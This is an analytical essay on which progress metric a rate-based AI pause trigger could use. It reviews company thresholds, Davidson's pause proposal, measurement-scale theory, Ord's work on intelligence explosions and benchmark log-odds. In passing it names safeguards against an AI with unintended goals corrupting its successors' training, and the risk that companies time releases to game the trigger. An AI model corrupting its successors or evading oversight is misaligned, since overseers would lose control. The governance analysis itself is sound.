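# Choosing the progress metric for an AI pause trigger based on the rate of progress

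## What a rate-based pause trigger is and what it asks of a metric

A pause trigger is a rule, written in advance, for when an AI developer or a government should halt or slow the development of more capable AI systems. The familiar kind is level-based and fires when a capability reaches a stated level, however quickly that happens. For example, a company might promise to stop training new models once its AI can do the work of its whole research staff. A rate-based trigger fires when progress speeds up. The same company might promise to stop once its models improve as much in one year as they used to in two, whatever they can do by then.

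Applying a rate-based trigger requires a progress metric, a number chosen to represent how advanced AI systems are at a given date. The trigger compares the metric's current rate of change with an earlier rate, the baseline. Several companies and researchers have written such rules, mostly without settling on a metric.

### Why some people want a trigger based on speed

The argument begins with AI companies using AI to do AI research. If each model helps its makers build the next one sooner, the time between an early warning and a dangerous capability shrinks, but testing models, securing them and writing rules for them may go no faster. A company could then pass an agreed danger level before the safeguards were ready, or reach a dangerous capability before the parties had agreed on a level.

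Tom Davidson describes several ways this could go wrong in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a note for AI companies from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. A company whose models improve quickly has to rerun its safety tests more often, may have no procedure for getting outside approval at that pace, and leaves its staff less time to speak up when colleagues break the rules. Davidson also points out that hardware currently limits developers, who have to wait for new chips or the money to buy them, and that each can roughly gauge a rival's progress from the rival's stock of computing power. Very fast progress from better software alone would remove both checks, and a company might rush because it could not rule out that a competitor had pulled far ahead.

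It has also proved hard to test whether a model has reached a given level. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of the company's threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but said that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. Given a metric, an auditor can calculate a rate of progress from past scores without first deciding what level is dangerous.

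A rate-based trigger never fires under steady progress, however capable the systems become. It can also fire on a burst of improvement among systems too weak to do much harm. Even people who want AI development to slow down often propose limits on the level of capability instead. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Within hours Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) used the phrase "speed limits" for part of Amodei's programme, but a rule that blocks a model at a capability threshold is level-based.

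### The four parts of a trigger

A rate-based trigger needs a metric, a baseline rate, a multiple of that rate, and a length of time for which the multiple must hold. If M(t) is the metric at date t, r₀ the baseline rate, k the multiple and T the length of time, the trigger fires when

(M(t) − M(t − T)) / T ≥ k × r₀.

If a metric rose by 10 points a year in the baseline period, a trigger with a multiple of two and a duration of six months fires when the metric has gained 10 points within six months. A stricter version would require the rate to stay above 20 points a year at every measurement in those six months, so one large jump could not satisfy it.

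*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that the baseline has to stay fixed. Suppose the rate grows by half every year and the rule compares it with the previous year's rate. A trigger set at twice the baseline would never fire, even though after four years the pace would be about five times the original. A longer required duration protects against flukes but delays the warning.

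Some rules also require that the speed-up plausibly come from AI doing AI research, not from larger budgets or more staff. Anterola and colleagues doubt that this condition is essential. They argue that faster progress would worsen the dangers of cyberattacks or biological weapons whatever its cause, and that the cause is harder for an outsider to establish than the speed-up itself.

### The companies' wordings

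Three leading developers have thresholds that refer to the speed of progress. All three revise the documents that contain them, so the date of the version matters. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026 and changed this threshold in two of the revisions.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, sets a threshold for automated research that the company can cross by reaching either a level of capability or a rate of progress. It reaches the level if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five. It reaches the rate if it observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in aggregate AI capabilities, and the automation of research plausibly accounts for much of the doubling. The policy defines doubling as two years' worth of baseline progress in one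 year, and illustrates this with a calculation in effective compute.

The July revision also tightened the baseline. Version 3.2, from April, compared progress only with the rate Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little to research. Progress must now also be double the fastest extended pace, over at least three generations of models, that the company has observed without such help. The two versions differ if human-driven progress slows to half its old pace and AI assistance doubles it again, so that the observed pace stays flat. This could have counted as crossing the threshold under the April wording, but Anthropic decided that it should not, because a flat trend may simply continue.

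Anthropic does not define the metric, and "aggregate capabilities" has no unit. In April, Anthropic ruled out one interpretation, the productivity of its researchers, and in July it conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The gap mattered in November 2026, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. On 9 November it published a safety document concluding that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The next day it declared in an amended prospectus that the company had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had just estimated the pace at 1.9 times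 the earlier rate on Anthropic's own capability index, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Because that interval includes the required doubling, the estimate could not have settled whether Anthropic had met the threshold.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which Anterola and colleagues quote, uses a higher multiple. A model crosses the line if it brings about a "generational model improvement" in one fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and if the company can sustain this pace for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its reasoning model o1 to o3. Its example of the shortened time is four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace. OpenAI does not define the size of a generation. Companies choose the names of their models,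 and without a metric nobody can tell whether a later step is as large as the one from o1 to o3.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 wording is the loosest. A model crosses the threshold if its use in AI development has led to "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". The wording specifies neither a metric nor what multiple of the historical rate counts as substantial.

### What follows when a company crosses the line

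At Anthropic, crossing the threshold brings safeguards but no automatic pause. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, central logs of all critical AI development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. It also recommends that any developer at this point make a strong argument that state-backed attackers, malicious insiders and the models themselves are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but it does not promise to meet that standard unilaterally. Anthropic firmly commits to delay only if it clearly leads and no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or if all the competitors at that level can show strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. In other cases, Anthropic decides whether to pause. Google DeepMind links its threshold to a level of security.

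Twenty days after declaring the threshold met, Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. It also paused the general release of new advanced models and announced a 14-day wait before newly trained AI may help with research on its successors, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei presented the delay as a voluntary step towards a higher standard of safety. In the same essay, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", WPXI reported.

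### Davidson's pause proposal

Davidson attached a pause to the trigger itself. His metric is software progress, meaning improvements in algorithms, data, prompts and supporting programs that let a company get more capability out of the same hardware. If the computation needed to train a model of a given ability halves every year, an AI that could triple this pace would halve it every four months, reducing it by a factor of eight in a year. Davidson regards any AI that could do this as extremely dangerous. He compares that progress to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in one year with no additional training computation, except that the starting point would be a system already capable of automating most AI research. Even faster progress might follow soon afterwards.

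Davidson therefore sets the trigger lower, at a doubling of the rate of progress. In Forethought's note he proposes that a company pause when it has made as much software progress in 18 months as it would have made in three years at the 2020–23 pace, and AI is plausibly the cause. For the company in the example, this means an eightfold fall in training requirements within 18 months. He chose this long a stretch of progress to make a fluke less likely. If AI is very probably the cause, he would accept one year's worth of progress in six months as the trigger. If the cause is unclear, he would have the company pause at least temporarily while it investigates.

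The long window makes the trigger slow. If the pace tripled overnight, nine months would pass before the previous 18 months contained three years' worth of progress (nine months' worth from before the change and 27 from after). Davidson recognises that a sudden speed-up would defeat this part of his rule, so he adds a level-based test. The company would also pause if its AI could do a set of AI research tasks on its own. The tasks would be chosen so that a model that failed them could not plausibly triple the pace.

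A company may continue past either warning sign if it already has protective measures. Davidson prioritises security good enough to stop a well-resourced state from stealing the model, controls that prevent an AI with unintended goals from corrupting the training of its successors, and a responsible outside organisation that signs off on high-stakes decisions. He offers these as a sketch in what he calls a rough research note.

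| Rule | Metric | Baseline | Multiple | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Aggregate capabilities, no unit | Expected pace without much AI help, and fastest extended pace seen without it | 2 | Not stated |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Generations of models | 2024 | 5 | "Several months" |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI progress, no unit | "Historical rates" | "Substantially" | Not stated |
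| Davidson, March 2025 | Software progress | 2020–23 | 2 | 18 months |

### The candidate metrics and the tests they face

When Anterola and colleagues turned the three company wordings into a numerical test, at five times the trend, they had to supply the metric themselves. The main candidates are these:

- Benchmark scores give the share of a fixed set of test problems that a model solves.
- Elo ratings, a system from chess, place models on a scale according to how often each one wins in head-to-head comparisons.
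- Composite indices such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combine many benchmarks statistically into one score per model.
- The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50 per cent.
- Effective compute multiplies the computation used in training by the efficiency of the algorithms, relative to a reference year.
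- Counts of research output add up things such as papers, finished experiments or lines of code.

A trigger that depends on "twice the rate" needs a metric on which equal steps represent equal amounts of progress. A ranking of models is not enough, because it shows only their order.

The metric also needs room to rise, because once the best systems score close to the maximum, the measured rate falls towards zero however fast the systems are improving. Anterola and colleagues preferred the ECI to the time horizon partly because, by May 2026, METR's test suite contained few tasks that the leading models could not complete.

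The metric should have some link to what people fear, which is AI that drives its own improvement faster than anyone can make it safe. Anterola and colleagues set a modest standard, accepting that a benchmark can miss important abilities and still reveal a change of pace. That is reasonable if the missing abilities improve roughly in step with the measured ones. But METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had doubled concerned well-specified tasks, and the ability to choose a research direction might improve at a different rate.

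The metric's data must arrive in time to act on. Davidson wants companies to measure their software progress every two months. Outside reviewers have been slower. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had already crossed an early-warning threshold, but it came out on 5 November, sixteen weeks later.

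Finally, the metric has to resist manipulation by anyone who would lose money from a pause. Anterola and colleagues warn that a company could delay a release to keep its measured rate below the line, and they suggest external audits. An audit helps outsiders only to the extent that they can see its evidence. Anthropic redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, defended the redactions by saying that the details could show other developers how to go faster, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

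## Which scales allow a growth rate, and how a change of scale alters acceleration

A trigger set at twice the baseline rate compares two slopes. The comparison is meaningful only if every equally valid way of assigning numbers to the same AI systems gives the same result, and many metrics fail that test. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (S. S. Stevens, 1946) classifies scales in a way that shows which ones pass. Most requirements for the metric follow from this classification and a little calculus.

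### Four types of scale

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether anyone could measure human sensations, such as how loud a tone seems. After seven years its 19 members still disagreed, mainly about what "measurement" meant. To try to settle the dispute, Stevens defined measurement broadly, as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules. He then sorted scales by how freely one can change the numbers without losing the information they convey.

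On a nominal scale the numbers are only names, like those on football shirts. An ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, gives only an order, so any relabelling that keeps the order is equally valid. An interval scale, such as Celsius, Fahrenheit or calendar dates, has meaningful differences, but its zero and unit are conventions, so one can replace every value x with ax + b, where a is positive. A ratio scale has a true zero and allows only multiplication by a constant, such as converting feet to inches. Lengths, weights, counts and periods of time are on ratio scales, though dates are not.

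A claim about the data has a definite meaning only if it stays true under every relabelling that the scale allows. If an AI's task length rises from 10 hours to 11, it has grown by 10 per cent, whether measured in hours or minutes. Percentage growth has no definite meaning for an index on an interval scale. A rise from 150 to 165 is 10 per cent, but subtracting 100 from every score, which loses no information, makes it a rise from 50 to 65, or 30 per cent.

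The index can still support a comparison of slopes. If it gained 7.5 points in the baseline year and 15 points this year, progress was twice as fast this year. Multiplying every score by three and subtracting 100 changes the gains to 22.5 and 45, but the second is still twice the first.

An ordinal scale only ranks models, so it cannot show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 1, 2 and 3, which looks like steady progress. Any other scores that keep the same order are equally valid. With scores of 1, 2 and 10, progress is eight times as fast in the second year as in the first. With scores of 1, 9 and 10, it is one eighth as fast.

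| Scale | Relabellings allowed | Percentage growth | Ratio of two slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any that keep the order | No | No |
| Interval | ax + b | No | Yes |
| Ratio | ax | Yes | Yes |

Statisticians have disputed these rules ever since. *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (Velleman and Wilkinson) complains that the people who build the scale types into statistical software ignore the early criticisms and several decades of advances in data analysis. *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement* (Hand, 1996) reports the common objection that statistical procedures make assumptions about how data are distributed but none about the type of scale, so anyone can average any numbers. Hand traces much of the dispute to researchers' different aims. Some want numbers that reflect real relations among the things measured, while others only want numbers that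 predict well.

People agree to a trigger set at a number of index points per year because they think twice the points means about twice the progress. Someone of the predictive school could write such a trigger, and it would be definite. But if a point near the top of the index represents far less progress than a point near the bottom, the trigger may stop development in a year of slow progress and fail to stop it in a year of fast progress.

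### How relabelling changes acceleration

Let A(t) be a metric, and let g be a smooth relabelling that keeps the order, so that its slope g′ is positive at every level. The relabelled metric is B(t) = g(A(t)). By the chain rule its rate is B′ = g′(A) × A′, and differentiating once more gives its acceleration:

B″ = g″(A) × (A′)² + g′(A) × A″.

The first term depends on the curvature of g and grows with the square of the rate. The second always has the same sign as the original acceleration, A″. When g bends downwards, as a logarithm does, the first term is negative and can outweigh the second.

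For example, a metric that goes 1, 4, 9, 16 in successive years gains 3, then 5, then 7, so it is accelerating. Its natural logarithm gains 1.39, then 0.81, then 0.58, so it is decelerating. A change of scale can also turn deceleration into acceleration. The square root of the number of years rises by less each year, but its fourth power is the accelerating series 1, 4, 9, 16.

An ordinal metric can be rescaled to show any pattern of growth. A frontier that rises without pause passes each level on one date. If each level is relabeled with that date, the metric becomes a straight line over time, with no acceleration. A single rising series on an ordinal scale therefore cannot show whether progress has sped up.

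A trigger usually asks for a multiple, so the ratio of two rates matters more than the sign of the acceleration. If A₀ and A₁ are the levels at an earlier and a later date, then

B′(t₁) / B′(t₀) = [g′(A₁) / g′(A₀)] × [A′(t₁) / A′(t₀)].

The relabelling multiplies the old ratio by the factor in the first bracket, which compares how much g stretches the scale at the two levels. Every such ratio stays the same only if g′ is the same at every level, so g must have the form aA + b. An interval scale allows exactly these relabellings, so a "k times the baseline" rule needs at least an interval scale. For a logarithm the factor is A₀/A₁, so if the metric has risen eightfold since the baseline period, an eightfold increase in its raw rate leaves its growth rate unchanged.

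### Hours and doublings

Suppose that the length of task an AI can complete is 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours on four dates a year apart.

| Year | Hours | Gain in hours | Doublings since year 0 | Gain in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 0 | – |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

If a metric measured in hours doubles every year, a trigger set at twice the first year's rate fires in the second year and again in the third, when progress is four times as fast as in the first. It would keep firing even if the baseline moved forward each year, because each year's gain is double the last. On a logarithmic scale, which counts doublings, the rate is constant, so the trigger never fires.

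Both calculations are correct. Hours lie on a ratio scale, which supports both a raw rate and a growth rate. The logarithm of a ratio scale is an interval scale, because changing units, such as from hours to minutes, only adds a constant to the logarithm. The theory of scales can rule out bad metrics, but both of these pass, so the parties to a trigger have to choose between them. Any steady exponential trend will eventually set off a trigger measured in hours, but a trigger measured in doublings requires the time per doubling to fall from a year to six months.

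Taking the logarithm does not permanently remove the problem. Suppose the task lengths in successive years are 2, 4, 16 and 256 hours, a series that grows faster than any exponential. The base-two logarithms are 1, 2, 4 and 8, so even the growth rate doubles every year, and a trigger that counts doublings fires each time. Taking the logarithm again gives 0, 1, 2 and 3, which rises by one each year with no acceleration.

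A trigger rule should not take the second logarithm here, because its result would depend on whether an auditor counts in hours or minutes. Stevens held that logarithms are proper only on ratio scales, which have a true zero. A count of doublings has no true zero, because its zero depends on the unit. In minutes, the same four task lengths are 120, 240, 960 and 15,360. The logarithm of the logarithm then rises by 0.20, 0.33 and 0.49 in successive years, so the series accelerates, which it did not do in hours.

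### Growth to infinity in a finite time

Acceleration depends heavily on the scale, but the philosopher Toby Ord found another feature of a curve that doesn't depend on it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) studies the mathematics of AI systems that help to build more capable successors. It begins with models in which the rate of progress depends only on the current level A, so that A′ = f(A).

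Growth is super-exponential if f(A)/A increases without limit as A rises, so that the growth rate eventually passes every constant. A more extreme possibility is what Ord calls singular growth, in which the metric passes every finite level before some fixed date. The time needed to climb a small step dA is dA/f(A), so the time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity is

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞.

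If the integral is finite, growth is singular. When A′ = A² and the metric starts at 1, the integral equals 1 and the metric reaches infinity after one unit of time. When A′ = A, growth is exponential and the integral is infinite. The case A′ = A log A is in between, with growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time.

Whether growth is super-exponential depends on the measure. The series 2, 4, 16, 256 is super-exponential, its logarithm is exponential, and the logarithm of that is linear. Singular growth, in which a quantity passes every finite level before a given date, depends less on the measure. If a quantity grows this way, so do its logarithm and the logarithm of its logarithm. Ord calls two measures similar if either one growing without bound implies that the other does too, and he shows that similar measures always agree about whether growth is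 singular.

Two progress metrics may disagree if one of them has a ceiling. In one example, the average time a system runs between failures goes to infinity on a certain date, while the share of tasks it gets right reaches 100 per cent on that date.

This helps a trigger very little, because the integral covers every level up to infinity and an auditor has only the scores up to today. Any finite stretch of data fits both a curve that goes to infinity and one that flattens out next year. Ord also concludes that local measurements can neither confirm nor exclude an explosion without strong assumptions about the form of f. He gives the example of a measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after. That looks explosive, but if the pattern continued, the measure would not reach infinity in finite time.

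Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, are more optimistic about what we can learn from finite data. They propose that AI operators monitor the elasticity of progress, which is the percentage by which the rate rises when the metric rises by 1 per cent. In their model, an elasticity that stays above 1 leads to singular growth. They claim that neither reweighting the benchmarks nor any order-preserving rescaling of the errors that go into the metric changes the elasticity.

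The claim is wrong because the metric's zero is arbitrary. A quantity that grows by a constant percentage has an elasticity of 1 when measured from its true zero. But Jafari and colleagues set the zero of their metric at a reference date. Measured from there, the same quantity has an elasticity of 0.5 once it has doubled since the reference date, and 0.9 once it has grown tenfold. Choosing another reference date changes the result. Taking the logarithm also changes it, turning an elasticity of 1 into 0.

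A speed-up can be dangerous without being singular. Ord observes that if AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, the world would get a decade of human-only progress every year. A trigger that required signs of singular growth would not fire in this case.

One quantity in Ord's analysis, the generation time, does not depend on the choice of capability scale. He treats AI's help with AI research as a loop, and the generation time is how long one round takes. For growth to be singular, generation times must shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, as with half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on. The gain per round need not increase, provided the total gain has no limit. Ord thinks it unlikely that generation times can approach zero, since training runs and experiments take some minimum time, but he suggests that governments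 might require leading developers to report their generation times.

Time in months is measured on a ratio scale, so everyone can agree when the generation time has halved. But a developer that makes half the improvement in half the time has not sped up. To distinguish this from a real acceleration, an auditor has to compare the sizes of two improvements, which again requires a capability scale.

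### Timing the passage between fixed levels

A trigger could also measure how long the frontier took to get from one fixed level of a metric to another, instead of how far the metric rose in a year. A change of scale relabels the levels but doesn't change the dates when the frontier reached them, so this measurement seems to require only that the scale put the levels in order.

Actual progress can be compared with a hypothetical curve of what human researchers would have achieved without AI help, an approach that fits Ord's tenfold example well. Each level actually reached is matched to the date when human researchers alone would have reached it. If the matching date moves forward two years in one calendar year, progress is twice as fast as it would have been. Relabelling the scale changes both curves in the same way, so the matching dates stay the same.

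When a frontier model first reaches a level with AI help, the date when people would have reached it without AI is a guess, because nobody has done so. Companies need this guess to apply their own rules. OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds both compare a step at today's levels with a step at lower levels, and treating the two steps as equivalent assumes an interval scale.

In the earlier example, the AI's task length rose from 1 to 8 hours in three years, doubling each year. If it reaches 32 hours in the fourth year, progress in doublings is twice as fast as before, because the last step would have taken two years at the old pace of one doubling a year. Progress in hours is six times as fast, because the extra 24 hours would have taken six years at the third year's pace of 4 hours a year. This meets Anthropic's twofold multiple on both scales, but OpenAI's fivefold multiple only in hours.

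Forecasts help to some extent. A company could publish the date it expects to reach each of several levels without AI help, and anyone could later see whether it arrived early. This prevents the company from picking a convenient scale afterwards. But forecasters usually extend a trend, and they have to choose a scale to draw it on.

The comparison is cleaner when two developers cross the same two levels. If the first took two years to get from the lower level to the higher one and a later developer took one year, the later one was twice as fast over that stretch on any scale. But later developers can copy published methods and buy better chips, so their speed is weak evidence of the pace at the frontier.

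### Does AI capability have a proper scale?

So far the argument has taken a metric's numbers at face value. Sceptics doubt that any available metric measures AI capability itself on an interval scale, whatever arithmetic the numbers allow. If they are right, the curvature of a graph of AI progress depends on an arbitrary choice of vertical scale.

Researchers disagree about what they want to measure. Ord cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills rather than the range of skills it has. Even if everyone agreed on a definition and ranked all AI systems in the same order, the ranking would not determine how far apart the systems are. Ord points out that progress in computer chess looks linear in Elo ratings only because those ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength.

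A metric can also have an excellent scale of its own but measure capability poorly. The number of dishes a chef prepares in an hour lies on a ratio scale, and better chefs may tend to prepare more of them, but preparing twice as many does not make a chef twice as good, because the count rises with skill at an unknown and uneven rate. The count will still usually rank the better chef higher, but it can't show how much better that chef is. Test scores have the same limitation, since they count correct answers exactly but relate to useful ability in some unknown way.

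Intuition doesn't identify the right scale either. If capability is measured in hours of task length, the step from 4 to 8 hours was as large as all previous progress from zero to 4 hours. If it is measured in doublings, the same step was only as large as the one from one second to two. Both are hard to believe as accounts of how much the systems improved.

Changes in the tests can also make steady progress look like acceleration. As models improve, researchers write new tests to tell them apart. If the newer tests spread similar models further apart than the older ones did, an index that combines both may start to rise faster when the newer tests are added, even though the systems improved steadily. A second index made from similar tests could show the same change, so its agreement with the first would not confirm that progress had accelerated.

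The sceptical argument is strong when a trigger depends on a small change in the rate of progress, but weaker when the change is large. The formula for the ratio of two slopes gives the range of true ratios if the parties can agree on a limit to the scale's distortion. If they agree that a point at today's level represents between half and twice as much progress as a point in the baseline period, a measured ratio of five means a true ratio between 2.5 and 10, so progress has sped up on any scale they would accept. A measured ratio of two means a true ratio between one and four, so progress may not have sped up at all. Requiring a higher ratio therefore makes a trigger less sensitive to the choice of scale, but also slower to respond.

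### Anchoring the scale to an outside quantity

The parties can narrow that range by tying the metric to something outside the tests that already has a good scale. The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang did this in a long-running dispute about American schools, where the choice of scale had changed the conclusions.

Researchers had reported that the average gap in test scores between black and white children was small when they started school and grew quickly in the first few years. Saying that a gap has grown means comparing a difference at one level with a difference at another, so it requires an interval scale, just as a claim of acceleration does. Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, treated the scores as ordinal and tried different order-preserving relabellings on reading results from two large national surveys. Plausible relabellings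 reversed the growth of the gap in one survey and greatly reduced it in the other. Without further restrictions on the scale, the data were consistent both with a small gap that shrank and with a gap that started at nothing and became substantial.

The economists then looked for a scale with a meaning outside the test. In *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7* (Bond and Lang, 2013), they replaced each score in each grade with the average number of years of education that children with that score eventually completed. If children who scored 11 completed 10.6 years on average and those who scored 12 completed 10.8, the two scores were 0.2 years apart. On this scale the gap was roughly constant from kindergarten to seventh grade, at about 0.7 years of education in reading and close to a full year in mathematics. A few facts about the children's social and economic background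 explained most of the gap.

The result depended on a correction for noise in the tests. A child's score reflects luck as well as knowledge, so children with very high or low scores tend to have less extreme outcomes than their scores suggest. Replacing scores with average outcomes therefore pulls everyone towards the middle and shrinks the gap between two groups. In the simplest case, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by the share of the variation in scores due to real differences in achievement. If the true gap stays at 0.9 years while this share rises from 50 to 80 per cent as children get older, the measured gap will grow from 0.45 to 0.72 years. Bond and Lang used children's earlier test results to estimate the shrinkage and undo it. Before the correction, their gap also appeared to grow rapidly.

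*The Black–White Education Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7* (Bond and Lang, 2018), the version that a journal published five years later, reported no racial component in how the gap developed over the first eight years of school. The earlier finding depended on how researchers scaled and corrected the tests, even though it had looked like a fact about schools.

One could anchor an AI metric in the same way, for example by replacing each score with the average amount of paid work that systems with that score can do. Noise would again need attention, because the index could show a false acceleration if its early tests were less reliable than its later ones. The economists had records of later education to use as an anchor, because thousands of children with the same score had already grown up. But when a frontier model reaches a new score for the first time, its effects on work or research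 become visible only months or years later. The anchor therefore has to be extrapolated for the newest scores, which matter most to a trigger.

An anchor also reflects whatever else usually follows a score. Bond and Lang warn that a constant gap does not mean that later schooling makes no difference, because low early scores may predict worse schools as well as weaker skills. Likewise, how much work customers get out of an AI system depends partly on the software around it and on how well they have learned to use it. An anchored metric could therefore speed up because customers had learned to get more out of older models.

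The outside quantity also needs justification. The economists found a similar pattern when they repeated their analysis with the average logarithm of earnings in place of years of education, but the results could have differed. Someone who anchors an AI metric to revenue still has to decide whether a step from one billion dollars to two billion equals a step from two billion to three billion or from two billion to four billion.

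The purpose of a pause trigger can guide the choice of scale. The worry is that safeguards will fall behind, so a natural way to measure a step in capability is by the amount of safety work it creates. The trigger should count doublings of task length if each doubling gives safety teams about the same amount of extra work, or hours if each additional hour does. Developers could investigate this using their records of how long they took to test and secure successive models, although changes in staffing and standards would also have affected those times.

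## Benchmark scores with a ceiling

Developers publish benchmark scores with almost every new model, which makes them the easiest progress metric to obtain. But the percentage of problems solved can't exceed 100, and it becomes a poor measure of the rate of progress well before it reaches 100.

### Why steady progress produces an S-curve

The problems in a benchmark differ in difficulty. While models are weak, nearly all the problems are far beyond them, so an improvement lets them solve only a few more. Later, many problems are just out of reach, and the same improvement lets them solve many more. Near the maximum score, only a few hard problems remain, and the score levels off.

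Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe this with a standard S-shaped curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

Here p is the score as a fraction, C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, so a model with C equal to D scores 50 per cent. The slope α is larger when the benchmark's problems are closer in difficulty. Ho and colleagues chose this curve because scores tend to follow a rough S-shape over time and as training computation grows. They accept that no single number fully captures a model's capability.

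If capability rises at the rate C′, the score rises at the rate α × p(1 − p) × C′. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the score is 50 per cent. The same improvement in capability adds about five times as many points there as at 5 per cent, and about fifty times as many as at 0.5 per cent.

In the table below, α is 1 and capability rises by one unit every half-year.

| Half-year | C − D | Score | Gain in points |
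|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 4.7% | – |
| 1 | −2 | 11.9% | 7.2 |
| 2 | −1 | 26.9% | 15.0 |
| 3 | 0 | 50.0% | 23.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 |
| 5 | 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 |
| 6 | 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 |
| 7 | 4 | 98.2% | 2.9 |

A trigger set at twice the first half-year's gain fires in half-years 2 to 5, although capability is not speeding up. If capability starts to rise twice as fast after half-year 6, the score goes from 95.3 to 99.3 per cent, a gain of only 4 points, and the trigger does not fire.

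### Log-odds

The usual remedy is to replace the score with its log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

L = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A score of 50 per cent has log-odds of 0, 90 per cent has 2.2 and 99 per cent has 4.6. On the S-curve above, the log-odds L equals α(C − D), so steady progress in capability becomes a straight line. The zero and the unit depend on which problems are in the set, so log-odds gives at best an interval scale. A one-unit gain on one benchmark need not match a one-unit gain on another.

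The straight line also depends on how difficulty is spread across the problems. If a benchmark had many easy problems, many very hard ones and few in between, its score would stall halfway while capability kept rising, and the log-odds would stall with it.

Ho and colleagues tested how well the log-odds of a model's score on a single benchmark predicts the logarithm of METR's time horizon. For GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the fit accounted for 75 per cent of the variation between models. The median over the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62 per cent. For SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, the predictions were worse than guessing the average. Log-odds on one benchmark is therefore a rough measure of progress on other tasks, even when the scores are accurate.

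### Three scores on ARC-AGI-3

Switching from percentage points to log-odds can reverse a conclusion about whether progress is accelerating. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. Players get no instructions and have to work out each game's rules and goal by trying things. ARC Prize announced it on 25 March 2026, and the best model at launch scored 0.50 per cent (*ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). The July and September scores below come from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, respectively.

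| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Log-odds | Days since last row | Points per day | Log-odds per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | −5.29 | – | – | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | −0.84 | 121 | 0.245 | 0.0368 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 0.52 | 41 | 0.794 | 0.0331 |

Progress in the second interval was 3.2 times as fast as in the first when measured in points, but about 10 per cent slower when measured in log-odds. A trigger set at twice the baseline would have fired in September on the points scale but not on the log-odds scale.

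Three scores from two developers illustrate the effect of the scale but do not establish a trend. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* records that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5 per cent around the start of June. With that score included, the log-odds rose more than three times as fast from June to July as from March to June, and then slowed to about half the June-to-July pace.

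The test also changed. When ARC Prize tested Opus 4.8, it rewrote the standard prompt to invite models to carry notes from one turn to the next. It did not retest the six earlier models, because that would have cost an estimated $40,000. It also tested Opus 5 only at the "high" setting for reasoning effort, while Astra's 62.7 per cent came from the "max" setting. At "high", Astra scored 54.8 per cent. With that figure, progress in the second interval is 2.5 times as fast as in the first when measured in percentage points, but about a third slower when measured in log-odds.

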